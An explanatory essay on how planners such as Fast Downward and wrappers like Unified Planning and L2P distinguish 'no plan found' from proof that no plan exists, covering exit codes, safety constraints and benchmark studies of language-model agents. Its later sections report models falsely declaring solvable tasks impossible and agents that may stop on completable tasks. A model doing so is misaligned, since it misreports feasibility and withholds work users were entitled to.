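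The merge put the new codes into the development version. In March 2026 the latest release on Fast Downward's mailing list was 24.06.1, which Helmert announced in *Fast Downward 24.06.1 released* (2025). It came out a year before the work on completeness began, so it and earlier releases still use the old codes and message.

### What the new code takes on trust

Code 11 is only as reliable as the planner's information about its components. Fast Downward assumes that a heuristic is safe unless its programmer has specified otherwise. While working on the checks, the developers found a component that the planner wrongly counted as safe. It gives every state the same value, and users can set that value to infinity, which makes every state look like a dead end.

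They corrected that case but disagreed about the default. In *default implementation for dead_ends_are_reliable()/is_safe()*, simon (2026) argued that programmers should have to state whether each new component is safe, because such errors could go unnoticed for years. Helmert thought the risk was small because heuristics usually solve a simplified version of the task, and he knew of only two in the literature that are unsafe by design, both essentially the same heuristic. He also pointed out that anyone who adds a heuristic must document whether it is safe, and so has to think about it.

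The landmark heuristic that rejected a goal state is a reason to agree with simon, since the warning in its documentation did not prevent the error in its code. Such mistakes also matter more now. When a search with a wrongly declared heuristic ran out of states, the planner used to return code 12, which means only that no plan was found, whereas the new version would return code 11, which means that no plan exists.

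A bug from the same month can also lead to a false claim of impossibility. One of the planner's open lists has an option meant to prevent unsafe pruning. In *Unwanted unsafe pruning*, simon (2026) writes that the planner ignores this option if all the heuristics are unsafe and all give the initial state an infinite value. It then reports that the initial state is a dead end and that there is no solution, even if the task is solvable. If the completeness check relied on that option, such a run would return code 11. Both the bug and the question of the default were still open in October.

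Checking the search configuration also can't detect errors made before the search starts. Two other bugs on Fast Downward's October list concern translator options. One option can make solvable tasks unsolvable, and the other can produce actions with incorrect preconditions.

### What the searches in a portfolio had shown

The old message was especially confusing in portfolios, which run several searches in turn and give each a share of the time. *Newbe question about searches* describes one such run, whose best plan had 112 steps. The user had set a ten-hour limit and was looking for short solutions to a sliding-block puzzle called khunpan. He knew of some with fewer than 80 steps. The searches that printed the message ended with code 12, and others ended with code 23, for a timeout.

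Helmert's reply explained that once a portfolio of this kind has a plan, it allows later searches to look only for better ones. After the plan with 112 steps, "no solution" could at most mean that none with 111 steps or fewer existed. Even that would follow only from a search that guarantees optimal plans, and many searches in the portfolio don't. The outcomes therefore supported quite different conclusions:

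| Outcome of a search | What it had shown |
|---|---|
| Plan with 112 steps | The puzzle is solvable, and a shortest plan has at most 112 steps |
| Code 12 before any search had found a plan | This search could not find a plan with its options |
| Code 12 after another search had found a plan | This search could not find a better plan with its options |
| Code 23 | This search did not finish in its share of the time |

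The user's own knowledge rules out the stronger reading of code 12. The portfolio never found a plan with fewer than 112 steps, so it never asked for anything shorter than 111. The solutions with fewer than 80 steps were always within the limit, and every search that ended with code 12 had missed them. (This assumes that his PDDL file allows those solutions and counts steps in the same way.)

A search in a portfolio can time out even when the overall time limit is generous. If the portfolio allots 1% of a ten-hour limit to one search, that search has only six minutes. The portfolio's total running time is therefore a poor measure of how long any one method has searched.

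If each step costs 1, he could check whether a plan with fewer than 80 steps exists by running a complete search with a bound of 80. With the new version, the search would either return such a plan or end with code 13, unless it ran out of time or memory first. Code 13 would mean that the shorter solutions he knew of were not plans for the task in his file, so he would have reason to look for a mistake in the file.

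A portfolio also has to combine its searches' codes into a single code. According to the documentation, code 2 means that at least one search found a plan and another ran out of time. Code 2 doesn't show whether any search ended with code 12, so a user has to check the log.

### Unified Planning's status values

Many users run a planner through another program, such as Unified Planning, a Python library that lets them describe a task once and pass it to any of several planners. Each planner needs an adapter, code that translates the task for the planner and the planner's answer for the library.

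In the Unified Planning library, a planner's answer includes one of nine status values. *Source code for unified_planning.engines.results* defines UNSOLVABLE_PROVEN for a task that has no plan and UNSOLVABLE_INCOMPLETELY for a search that failed without showing whether a plan exists. TIMEOUT and MEMOUT mean that the planner ran out of time or memory. Two values describe errors and unsupported tasks, two describe finished plans, and the last marks an intermediate result. Among the failures, the library treats only UNSOLVABLE_PROVEN as definitive, meaning that further work can't improve the answer.

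The name UNSOLVABLE_INCOMPLETELY misleadingly suggests that the task is unsolvable to some degree. It also applies to tasks that have a plan, so "unsolved" would have been clearer.

The library sometimes changes a planner's result from UNSOLVABLE_PROVEN to UNSOLVABLE_INCOMPLETELY. In temporal planning, a task may state a minimum gap between two events, such as 0.001 seconds. If a planner considers only plans with gaps of at least 0.01 seconds, its proof that no plan exists doesn't cover plans with shorter gaps, so the library changes the result. It does the same if the task doesn't state a minimum gap but the planner imposes one.

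The user documentation is less precise than the code. The table in Unified Planning's *Operation Modes* lists only seven of the nine values, omitting UNSOLVABLE_INCOMPLETELY and UNSUPPORTED_PROBLEM. The page also describes the library's simplest mode as returning a plan or declaring the task unsolvable. A programmer who relied on this page might therefore treat every result without a plan as proof that no plan exists.

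#### Translating a planner's codes

An adapter can translate Fast Downward's exit code 12 into UNSOLVABLE_INCOMPLETELY, code 22 into MEMOUT and code 23 into TIMEOUT. Code 11 is harder to translate because its meaning depends on the version. In the new version it corresponds to UNSOLVABLE_PROVEN. In earlier releases it meant only that no plan existed within the current bound, so the adapter also has to know whether the user set a bound.

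None of the nine values fits code 13. UNSOLVABLE_PROVEN would be too strong, since a plan with a higher cost may exist, while UNSOLVABLE_INCOMPLETELY would leave out what the planner has proved. UNSOLVABLE_INCOMPLETELY is safer, and the adapter could put the bound in the log messages that accompany the result.

Even a correct status does not include the reason for the failure. Rudra (2025), a doctoral student in robotics who generates PDDL files automatically, asked in *Error msg and mutex response parsing for failed plans* whether the library could report which combination of facts had caused the failure. This information would help a program that writes its own tasks determine whether the goal is impossible or the generated file is faulty.

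### How wrappers lose the distinction

Suppose a planner proves variant 2 unsolvable and runs out of time on variant 3. A wrapper, which is a program that calls the planner for another program, may return the plan if the planner finds one and an empty value otherwise. It then returns an empty value for both variants, so the caller can't tell them apart, although the sensible next step is to revise the task for variant 2 and to allow more time for variant 3.

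An example in Unified Planning's documentation removes an action from a task, requests a new plan and prints only the result's plan field, which contains "None". The result also includes a status, but the example doesn't use it. Programmers tend to copy examples, so their code may ignore the status too.

up4ros, which makes Unified Planning available to programs on the Robot Operating System, keeps the distinction in one place and drops it in another. When a robot's program asks for a plan, the wrapper sends the full status as feedback. The final result that follows has only two fields, a true-or-false value for success and a text. A program that waits for the result and tests the first field can't tell a proof from a timeout. Numbers can cause trouble too: in up4ros, 13 stands for a timeout, whereas in the new Fast Downward it stands for a task that is unsolvable within the bound.

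L2P, a Python library for planning with language models, uses a model to write PDDL files and can pass them to Fast Downward. Its function for running the planner returns a true-or-false value and a message. Exit code 11 produces a message that the search found the problem unsolvable, and exit code 12 produces one that the search was incomplete and did not solve the problem. A person reading the message can tell the two cases apart, but a program that checks only the true-or-false value gets "False" for both.

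L2P also has a fixed list of exit codes, in which the codes for searches that stop without an error end at 12. If Fast Downward returned code 13, L2P would report "Unhandled exit codes" and present a valid result about short plans as a malfunction. This would happen only if the user chose a preset configuration that included a bound.

L2P extracts a plan only if the exit code is exactly 0. Code 2 means that a portfolio found a plan while another of its searches timed out, but L2P's function handles it in the same way as code 13 and returns "False". The caller would conclude that planning had failed, although the planner had found a plan.

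### What each code supports

The table below applies if the planner works correctly, and only to the task that the planner received.

| Fast Downward code | What a user may conclude | Closest Unified Planning status |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3, from a search | A plan exists | SOLVED_SATISFICING, or SOLVED_OPTIMALLY if the search guarantees an optimal plan |
| 11, up to release 24.06.1 | No plan exists within the current bound, or none at all if there was no bound | UNSOLVABLE_PROVEN, but only if there was no bound |
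| 11, after the 2026 change | No plan exists for the task as written | UNSOLVABLE_PROVEN |
| 12 | The search ended without a plan and may have skipped one | UNSOLVABLE_INCOMPLETELY |
| 13, after the 2026 change | No plan cheaper than the bound exists | None |
| 20 to 24 | The translator or the search reached a time or memory limit | TIMEOUT or MEMOUT |
| 30 to 37 | Nothing about whether a plan exists | INTERNAL_ERROR or UNSUPPORTED_PROBLEM |

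## Safety constraints and the people who read the report

When a user adds a safety constraint and the planner then finds no plan, the user has to decide whether to keep the constraint. Suppose the robot works in the building of variant 3, which has the detour through D and E. With no rule about room B, the planner returns the four-step plan that takes the parcel through it. The operator then bars the parcel from B, perhaps because it contains chemicals and B is a kitchen. The planner is still limited to four steps, so it prints "no plan found", even though the detour would deliver the parcel in five. If the operator takes the message to mean that the rule makes the delivery impossible, they may drop the rule and let the robot carry the chemicals through the kitchen.

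### Removing every plan or making plans harder to find

A constraint can't create new plans, but it may remove every plan, as in variant 2, or leave only longer ones, as in variant 3.

As Krarup and colleagues point out, a constraint can make the search for the remaining plans harder or easier. It may save work by removing partial plans that looked promising but led nowhere. It may also change the order in which the planner tries actions, sometimes only because of how the program stores them. In variant 3, the constraint reduces the number of permitted states from 30 to 24 but puts the goal one step further away. Breadth-first search must expand at least 12 states before reaching the goal without the constraint, and at least 13 with it. The two effects almost cancel here, but either could outweigh the other on a larger task.

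Removing the constraint and running the planner again can show that the constraint affected the search, but not that it removed every plan. In both buildings, the four-step search finds the route through B once the rule is gone. To find out whether a safe plan exists, the user has to keep the constraint and either raise the limit or run a search that can prove there is none.

### What a safe agent should refuse

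*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) was an early attempt to build such constraints into a planner. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human being. In one example, a user tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90%, and the agent does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody has backed up.

They propose two kinds of constraint. Let W₀ be the state of the world when the agent receives its order, and Wⱼ the state after its j-th action.

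- **dont-disturb(C)** requires that if C is true in W₀, it stays true in every later state Wⱼ.
- **restore(C)** requires only that if C is true in W₀, it is true again when the plan ends, unless the goal itself requires C to be false.

For the parcel, the condition C is "the parcel is not in B". Only dont-disturb expresses the rule, because a plan that carries the parcel through B and leaves it outside B still satisfies restore.

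Before the planner adds an action to a plan, it tests whether any of the action's effects could violate a dont-disturb constraint. If so, it has four options:

1. *Disavow* the effect, if it was already true at the start and so does no new damage.
2. *Confront* it, if it occurs only under some condition, by making sure that this condition is false.
3. *Evade* it, by first creating circumstances in which the constraint permits the effect.
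4. *Refuse* the action and look for another way to reach the goal.

Suppose the constraint says that every file must either exist or have a copy on tape, and the planner considers deleting a file. The file exists at the start and deletion always removes it, so the planner must either copy it to tape first or refuse to delete it.

Refusing one action is different from refusing the whole request. Weld and Etzioni write that if the agent can free disk space only by deleting valuable files, it should refuse the request. That condition covers every possible plan, so to establish it the agent would need a proof that no safe plan exists.

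Their planner can't always supply one. They note that the constraints may make the search much deeper or even endless. In a footnote they add that the test for violations can be too cautious when the planner hasn't yet settled which objects an action involves, so it may miss some safe plans, though the plans it returns are still safe. The paper gives no separate rule for an agent that stops without a plan in this way. Refusing protects the files in either case, but the user also needs to know whether a longer search might help.

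With restore constraints, a failed search has the opposite result. The planner first plans for the user's goal without considering tidiness, then adds clean-up goals, such as recompressing a file after reading it. If it runs out of ways to achieve one clean-up goal, it abandons that goal and tries the next.

This exhausted search doesn't prove that the mess was unavoidable. Weld and Etzioni explain that the planner may have chosen an action in the first phase that leaves a permanent mess, when another action would have reached the goal without one. Letting the planner reconsider that choice could require searching through every way of reaching the goal. They report that the problem didn't arise in the cases they investigated, and suggest that this is because most actions in software and kitchens are reversible. Dropping a constraint after a failed search is reasonable when the worst outcome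 is an uncompressed file, but not when the constraint protects people.

### Trajectory constraints in PDDL

PDDL3, the version of the planning language for the fifth International Planning Competition, added constraints on the states a plan passes through. Gerevini and Long (2005) call them state trajectory constraints in *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3*. The simplest is (always φ), which a plan satisfies if φ is true in every state S₀, S₁, ..., Sₙ it passes through. Others require φ to be true at some point, at most once, or within a certain time.

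Unlike dont-disturb, "always" also covers the initial state. If the parcel starts in B, the constraint "the parcel is always outside B" is false from the start, so the task is unsolvable. The dont-disturb version doesn't apply, because the condition was already false, and the robot can carry the parcel out. An unexpected proof that no plan exists may therefore mean only that the initial state violates a constraint.

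Weld and Etzioni chose their definition partly so that constraints could never contradict each other. An agent that does nothing satisfies all of them. But consistent constraints don't guarantee a plan that reaches the goal, and variant 2 has no such plan.

A PDDL3 domain file can contain rules that are not physical limits, such as legal requirements or operating procedures. Gerevini and Long define these as equivalent to extra goals, so a planner that follows the definition never returns a plan that breaks one. The language doesn't specify how a planner should report failure. If the planner reports only "unsolvable", the user learns that the goal and the constraints can't all be satisfied together, but not whether the robot could reach the goal without the constraints. The user needs to know this because people can waive a rule, unlike a physical limit.

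#### Constraints that a plan may break

PDDL3 also has soft constraints, or preferences, which a plan may break at a penalty. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) gives two reasons why a planner may achieve only some of its goals: the goals conflict, or achieving them all would take too much computation. A plan that breaks a preference doesn't show whether the reason was a conflict in the task or a limit of the planner.

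Suppose the rule about B is a preference, and each step adds 1 to a plan's penalty while breaking the rule adds 10. In variant 2, the best plan goes through B and has a penalty of 4 + 10 = 14. In variant 3, the same route also has a penalty of 14, but the detour has a penalty of 5. A planner that stops at the first valid plan may return the route through B in both variants, since a plan that breaks a preference is still valid. Making the constraint soft replaces "no plan found" with a plan that breaks the rule, and the user still doesn't know whether breaking it was necessary.

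A proof that 14 is the lowest possible score would show that variant 2 has no safe plan. A safe plan, meaning one that respects the rule, scores only its number of steps, so it would need at least 14 steps. But if variant 2 had a safe plan, it would have one with at most seven steps.

### When "no plan" means "safe"

In other applications, the goal is something that should never happen. Penetration testers attack a computer system to find its weaknesses, and a planner can help by searching for a sequence of actions that leads to a break-in. According to *Fast Detection of Unsolvable Planning Instances Using Local Consistency*, testers consider the system safe if no plan for an intrusion exists. Verification uses the same reasoning to show that a system can't reach a forbidden state.

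A user who mistakes a timeout for a proof now makes the opposite practical error:

| | Delivery under a safety rule | Search for an attack |
|---|---|---|
| A plan shows that | the robot can deliver safely | the system has a weakness |
| A proof that no plan exists shows that | the rule and the delivery conflict | the model contains no attack |
| Reading a timeout as such a proof may lead the user to | drop a rule that costs little | approve a system that is open to attack |

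The same level of confidence may be enough for a delivery but not for a security test. With even odds at the start and a planner that finds 90% of existing plans, the probability that no plan exists is about 0.91 after a timeout. If testers approved every system where this planner found no attack, one in 11 approved systems would have a weakness. An attacker may also search for longer than the testers did.

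#### Making a bad state unreachable

In *Planning Task Shielding*, Pozanco, Totis and colleagues (2026) change a task's actions until no plan reaches the bad state. In their example approval process, an application should never be both approved and escalated for review. If the application has complete documents and there are concerns about the client, the planner finds a plan that reaches this state: submit the application, escalate it, then approve it directly. One repair is to allow direct approval only for clients marked as safe.

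One of several methods tested on 90 tasks collects plans that reach the bad state and computes the smallest set of changes that blocks them all. When it collected only ten plans per task, other plans still reached the bad state on 50 tasks. With a limit of 100 plans it succeeded on 49 tasks, and with a limit of 10,000 it ran out of memory on 43. Blocking every known plan that reaches the bad state is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than a proof that no such plan exists.

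A simpler method succeeded on all 90 tasks. It picks one fact that is false at the start and that the bad state requires, then changes the actions so that none can make that fact true. This usually takes more changes than necessary, but it provides a short proof that the bad state is unreachable.

Other methods try changes one after another and call a planner each time. Pozanco and colleagues describe two outcomes of each call. If the task is unsolvable, the search for changes has succeeded. Otherwise, the planner returns a plan that shows which actions still need attention. A program must handle timeouts separately, because if it treated a timeout as unsolvability, it would stop at a change that hadn't been shown to work.

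One version of this search tests the idea that a difficult task is close to an unsolvable one by favouring changes that make plans longer or slower to find. It did no better than the versions without this guidance, and Pozanco and colleagues conclude that plan length and solving time are not a reliable signal. The experiment concerns which changes to try next, not timeouts directly, but it gives no support to the idea that a system is nearly safe because a planner struggles to find an attack.

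Each repair is checked by running the same planner again on the changed task. A certificate would be a stronger check, because the user wouldn't have to trust that planner twice.

A correct proof doesn't show that the repaired system is useful. Some of the changes disabled an action. In Blocksworld, for example, the program added the precondition that a block is on top of itself, which can never be true. A similar change could make the approval process safe by preventing all approvals. A tester should therefore check both that the bad state is unreachable and that an ordinary application can still succeed.

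### Does an unspecified failure mislead?

These examples suggest an argument against planners that print only "no plan found":

1. Users take the message to mean that no plan exists.
2. The possible reasons for the failure call for different actions.
3. The planner often has the information needed to tell them apart.

If all three are true, the message leads people to make avoidable mistakes.

#### How people read the message

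The first premise has the least direct support. Two groups of researchers have studied how people question planners, but neither tested what people conclude from a bare "no plan found". Krarup and colleagues collected 168 questions from 15 people about plans in three scenarios, but each scenario had a plan, so there was no failure to interpret. In the user studies in *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019), Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues told participants that a task was unsolvable and asked which explanation they preferred.

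There is some indirect evidence that users take "no plan was found" to mean "no plan exists". Fox and colleagues say that users ask "Why can't you do that?" when a planner fails to find a plan, which assumes that the task is impossible. The same paper suggests answering "why didn't you do something else?" by inserting the user's preferred action and planning again from there. If the planner then finds no plan, a user would naturally take this as a reason to reject the action, though the planner may just have run out of time.

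Krarup and colleagues build a similar step into their system, where users add constraints and compare the resulting plans. If the planner returns no plan for a constrained task, the user can go back to an earlier plan or try a different constraint. For a safety constraint, going back may mean accepting a plan that doesn't satisfy it.

The Fast Downward user with the sliding-block puzzle, however, guessed correctly that "no solution" applied only to the search that printed it, and experienced users may often be this careful. The message is still a problem for them, because they can't tell from it what to do next. A program that receives only "true" or "false" has no information to distinguish a failed search from an unsolvable problem.

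#### What to do next

The second premise is easier to support, because the best next step depends on why the search ended:

| Reason the search ended | Sensible next step |
|---|---|
| It reached a time or memory limit | Allow more resources or try another planner |
| It ran out of states but may have skipped plans | Run a complete search |
| It ruled out plans up to a bound | Raise the bound |
| It proved that no plan exists | Check the model, then change the goal or relax a constraint |

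When there is a safety constraint, the serious mistake is to confuse the first row with the last. Suppose a safe plan exists in one out of 11 cases after a timeout, as in the security example, and another half-hour of search would find it half the time. The extra search then prevents a needless breach of the constraint in one case out of 22, so it is worth doing if preventing a breach is worth more than 22 half-hours of search. A rule that protects people easily meets that condition, but one that keeps files compressed perhaps does not.

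*Fast Detection of Unsolvable Planning Instances Using Local Consistency* describes support systems in which a human operator makes the planning decisions and uses the planner to find out whether a plan exists. If the planner gives the same message for a timeout and a proof, the operator can't tell whether it ran out of time or proved that no plan exists.

#### What the planner can report

The third premise is true of the immediate reason for stopping, since a program can detect whether it reached a limit or ran out of states to expand. It is harder to establish whether the program may have skipped a plan, and Fast Downward needed new checks for this in 2026. But a planner can at least record when it uses a rule that may remove plans. For example, Weld and Etzioni's planner could record each time it rejected an action because of the test that can be too cautious.

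A planner can't report everything the user wants to know. After a timeout, for example, it usually can't report how close it was to an answer.

Part of the reason for vague failure messages may be historical. *Fast Detection of Unsolvable Planning Instances Using Local Consistency*, from 2013, notes that every task in the planning competitions up to then had a plan. A planner that returned no plan in those competitions had always failed to find one that existed, so there was little reason to distinguish "no plan was found" from "no plan exists".

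### When a more precise answer is unavailable or useless

One objection to demanding a proof after every failure is that the proof may take too much computation. Fox and colleagues write that planners are typically not very good at proving that no plan exists. This is a good objection, but it doesn't apply to reporting a timeout as a timeout, which takes almost no effort. The consistency checks on small sets of variables can also prove quickly that no plan exists, so the researchers who developed them recommend running them routinely before the planner starts.

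Under a deadline, the difference between "no plan was found" and "no plan exists" may not change what a robot does, but it may change what people do afterwards. If the robot must leave within ten seconds, a plan that takes a minute to find is no better than no plan. Weld and Etzioni's agent would presumably refuse an unsafe order in both cases. But if the same delivery is due every morning, an operator who knows that the search timed out can let the planner run overnight, while one who thinks the delivery is impossible may remove the safety rule. The difference is irrelevant only if nobody will use the result again and the response to a failure is safe in either case.

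A certificate also explains nothing to most users, who need a reason short enough to compare with what they know about the building.

### Explaining failure by the first unreachable subgoal

Sreedharan and colleagues look for the reason no plan exists in the subgoals that any plan would have to achieve. In their example, a user asks for a taxi for herself and three friends, and the service replies that this is impossible. The explanation is that the taxi would at some point have to hold three passengers, which new city regulations forbid.

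An unsolvable task has no plans from which to extract subgoals. The method therefore starts with simplified versions of the task that leave out some facts. If a user is surprised that there is no plan, they may be overlooking something, and a simplified version stands in for what they have in mind. The program then proceeds as follows:

1. It adds missing facts to the simplified task until no plan exists.
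2. It goes back to a slightly simpler version that still has plans, and finds conditions that every plan for it must meet at some point (landmarks).
3. It tests these conditions in order on the unsolvable version, and reports the first one that is unreachable.

In variant 2, the simplified task could leave out the fact that the gripper is empty, and with it the rule about B. The robot can then carry the parcel through B, and every plan must pick up the parcel, hold it in B, hold it in C and drop it there. With the rule restored, the robot can still pick up the parcel but can't hold it in B. The explanation is that every delivery in the model takes the parcel through B, which the rule forbids.

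The explanation depends on which landmarks the program finds. If it looks only for single facts, it finds "the parcel is in the gripper", "the robot is in B" and "the robot is in C", each of which is still reachable on its own. The method then uses the final goal instead and reports that the parcel can't reach C, which the user already knew.

The tests in step 3 also have to be conclusive. Each one is a planning task, so it can time out too. Suppose the program tests subgoals on variant 3 but stops each search after three steps. Reaching the state where the robot holds the parcel in C takes four steps, so the program doesn't find it and might report that the robot can't reach C with the parcel. This false report would probably convince more people than a plain timeout message because it gives a specific reason.

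#### What users preferred

Sreedharan and colleagues recruited about 120 people online for two studies. Participants read a conversation in which one person proposes a plan for moving a package and another asks for an alternative that meets an extra constraint. Participants then chose the best explanation of why no plan meets the constraint.

In the first study, people chose among three explanations, which were an unreachable subgoal, that subgoal with one failed plan, and a list of three failed plans. Of the 39 people whose answers counted, about 95% chose an explanation that included the subgoal. In the second study, a single failed plan replaced the list of three, and about 75% of roughly 60 people chose an explanation that included the subgoal.

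The first result is clear, but the second is weak. Two of the three options included the subgoal, so about 67% of people would have chosen one of them at random. A difference of eight points could easily be chance in a group of that size. Both studies also measured preference, not understanding, so they don't show whether people who receive such an explanation make better decisions or would notice if the explanation were wrong.

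The method was practical on the researchers' test tasks, which they had made unsolvable by adding constraints. When the program had no information about which facts the user was missing, it took less than a second on average in an elevator domain and about six minutes in a domain with planetary rovers.

### What a useful report states

A report on a failed search should give a user enough information to choose the next step without knowing how the planner works. It should state:

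- why the search stopped, and whether it may have skipped plans,
- which plans it ruled out, such as all plans up to a certain length,
- which constraints were in force, and whether the planner found a plan without them,
- for a proof, the reason in terms of the task, and where to find the certificate if there is one,
- what the user could try next.

For variant 3 and a limit of four steps, the planner could print: "No plan of four steps or fewer delivers the parcel while keeping it out of B. The search did not cover longer plans. Without the rule about B, a four-step plan exists. A higher limit is worth trying before changing the rule."

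For variant 2, after an exhaustive search, the planner could print: "No plan of any length delivers the parcel while keeping it out of B. In the model, the only way out of A leads to B. If A has another door, add it to the model and run the planner again."

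## How language-model agents handle unachievable goals

A language model writes a plan token by token, as it writes any other text. It keeps no list of states still to expand, so it can't show that no plan exists by exhausting that list. An answer that a goal is impossible is therefore a judgement, and its wording alone doesn't show whether anything supports it. Even if the model first works through many routes in text, it has no mechanism to ensure that it has tried them all.

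A judgement can still come with an argument. For variant 2 of the parcel task, this could be the observation that the only way out of A leads to B, or an inductive set for a program to check. The check doesn't depend on how the model arrived at the set. Without such an argument, the user can rely only on the model's past accuracy.

### Two errors

A model can go wrong in two ways. In a *missed impossibility*, it fails to recognise that a task has no plan, and usually proposes one that can't work. In a *false claim of impossibility*, it reports that no plan exists for a task that has one.

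A program that never calls a task impossible makes no false claims of impossibility, but it misses every unsolvable task. Calling every task impossible has the opposite effect. How far to trust an answer of "impossible" depends on both error rates. Suppose half of the tasks are unsolvable and a model recognises 90% of them. If it also wrongly rejects 5% of the solvable tasks, its "impossible" answers are right about 95% of the time. If it wrongly rejects half of the solvable tasks, those answers are right about 64% of the time.

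The two errors also differ in how easily a user can catch them. If an agent proposes a plan for an unachievable goal, a validator can replay the plan and reject it, so the error does little harm if someone checks the plan before the agent acts. A false claim that no plan exists is harder to catch because the agent supplies no plan to replay.

### Fifty tasks with hidden models

In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) measured both rates on the same tasks. They wrote 50 planning tasks in PDDL, ten in each of five domains, and gave the language models only plain-English descriptions. The hidden PDDL model determined whether each action was applicable, whether the goal was reached and whether a plan existed.

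Two tasks in each domain were unsolvable. The researchers made them by slightly changing solvable tasks, for example by removing the only truck in the destination city or asking for a tower of blocks that would have to stand on itself.

They ran the tasks in two settings:

- **Offline.** The model returned a complete plan or the word "unsolvable". The researchers compared six prompting strategies, from a direct request to Tree of Thoughts, which has the model propose and score several partial plans before it continues with the best.
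- **Online.** The model acted step by step through tools. It could look at the current state, take an action, or declare the task unsolvable. An action whose preconditions didn't hold ended the run. The three agent designs were ReAct, which alternates reasoning and tool calls, and two extensions of it, one with a memory for lessons from rejected calls and one with a critic that reviews each proposed action.

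Four models ran once with each of the nine methods on all 50 tasks, which makes 1,800 runs, 360 of them on unsolvable tasks.

| Model | Recognised offline (of 60) | Recognised online (of 30) | Best success rate on solvable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4 | 0 | 27.5% |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 6 | 77.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0 | 1 | 25.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10 | 3 | 65.0% |

In total, the models recognised 32 of 360 impossibilities, or 8.9%. They made one false claim in 1,440 runs on solvable tasks.

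Even the 8.9% figure overstates how well the models recognise unachievable goals, because 13 of the 22 offline successes came from a single task. In that task, a robot has to move balls, but neither of its grippers is free or holding a ball, so it can never pick one up. Each task was run 24 times offline, so the models recognised this one about half the time and the other nine in only 9 of 216 runs. Some of those nine were also impossible for simple reasons, such as the cyclic tower, which can be explained in one sentence.

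Even the best planner, GPT-4o prompted to reason step by step, recognised only three of the ten unsolvable tasks, though it solved 31 of the 40 solvable ones. Agents with a critic recognised none of the unsolvable tasks. In the online setting, about nine in ten failures to recognise an unsolvable task ended when the agent tried an action that wasn't applicable.

When a model in this experiment called a task impossible, it was right 32 times out of 33. When it didn't, the user learned almost nothing, because 18.6% of those runs were unsolvable, compared with 20% of all runs. The accuracy of the claims depends on how common unsolvable tasks are. If only one request in 100 were impossible, and the model called solvable and unsolvable tasks impossible at the same rates as in the experiment, its claims would be right 56% of the time. That figure is imprecise because the rate of false claims is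 estimated from a single one.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose older models that don't reason at length before answering, because the prompting strategies were designed for such models. They ran each combination once and included only ten unsolvable tasks, which is a small sample. GPT-5 wrote the English descriptions from the PDDL files, and the researchers checked them by hand but don't rule out remaining errors. If a description left out the obstacle that made a task unsolvable, a model's plan could be valid for the task as described.

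### Models that reason before they answer

OpenAI launched o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, claiming it could identify unsolvable problems. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) tested an early version, o1-preview, on 100 small Blocksworld tasks, adding a requirement to each goal that made it impossible to satisfy. They gave the model the full PDDL so that it couldn't interpret "A on B" as allowing another block between A and B.

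The model recognised 27 of the 100 tasks as unsolvable. For 54 it wrote a full plan, which couldn't work. For the other 19 it returned an empty plan without explanation. Valmeekam and colleagues counted these as wrong, since an empty plan is correct only when the goal already holds. As with a wrapper's empty value, the user can't tell whether there was nothing to do, no plan was found, or no plan exists.

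o1-preview called none of 600 solvable Blocksworld tasks impossible. When the researchers replaced all names with random strings, which leaves the logic of the tasks intact, the model recognised 16% of the unsolvable tasks but also called 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. In this test set, that is 16 correct claims of impossibility and 69 false ones. Earlier models had generally scored zero on both measures because they never called anything impossible.

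The finished o1 also falsely claimed that problems had no solution. Goebel and Zips (2025), in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, compared nine language models with Fast Downward on 93 competition problems. They report that o1 sometimes concluded that no solution existed and gave no plan, but they don't say how often. Fast Downward found plans for all but two of the problems, so nearly all such conclusions must have been wrong. It failed on the other two within a 600-second limit, so they may have plans too.

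#### Mazes without a way through

More recent models do much better on a simpler problem. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *From Pixels to BFS*, showed models pictures of mazes and asked for the shortest path or a report that the goal was unreachable. Of the 100 mazes in the main set, 28 had no path to the goal. GPT-5.4 said the goal was reachable in 25 of these 28 without reasoning, and in 6 with a medium reasoning budget. The paper's overall results list only five mistakes about reachability in the second run, so one of the figures must be slightly off. GPT-5.5 made one such mistake in 100 mazes.

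Ten larger mazes, on 20-by-20 grids, were harder for GPT-5.5. It recognised all three that had no path to the goal, but it also declared the goal unreachable in a maze that has a 41-step path, and it ran out of output before answering on two others. Seven solvable mazes are far too few to estimate an error rate, but the one false claim shows that the model still makes this error. A breadth-first search over at most 400 squares would have determined almost instantly whether each maze had a path.

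Some wrong answers began with a misreading. Claude Opus 4.6 transcribed a 9 by 9 maze as 11 by 11, with walls in the wrong places, and reported a 14-step path that ran through walls in the actual maze. A model that mistakenly adds a wall could also declare a reachable goal unreachable, even if it searches the transcribed maze correctly.

#### Models that rival classical planners

The strongest results on planning by language models don't measure either error. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 new tasks from eight competition domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, and the best classical planner, given 30 minutes per task, solved 234. The researchers counted valid plans and mentioned no unsolvable tasks. They prompted the models for a plan and gave them no way to answer that none exists.

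A failure to find a plan is stronger evidence that none exists when the planner is better, and the same is true of a timeout. If all 360 tasks have plans, Gemini 3.1 Pro fails to solve 32% of them. At that rate, a user who starts with even odds that a plan of this kind exists should put the probability that none exists at about 0.76 after the validator rejects the model's plan. The user needs the validator to make this inference, because an invalid plan can look just like a valid one.

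### Agents with missing tools

An agent that books flights or edits files depends on the tools it can call, so a task can become impossible if one is missing. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) built 1,036 such tasks for *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*. They had three strong models solve tasks from existing collections, then removed the tools that every successful run had used. The models under test had to decide, before acting, whether to stop.

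All nine models often carried on with impossible tasks. GPT-5.5 did so on 23.5% of them, and Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 73.9%. Reasoning before answering consistently helped. Dividing the work between a planning agent and an executing agent reduced the average rate of carrying on from 54.6% to 17.5%.

That last result is hard to interpret, because the measures Cheng and colleagues define don't include how often an agent stops on a task it could have completed. The pair of agents may be better at spotting missing tools, or it may simply stop more readily.

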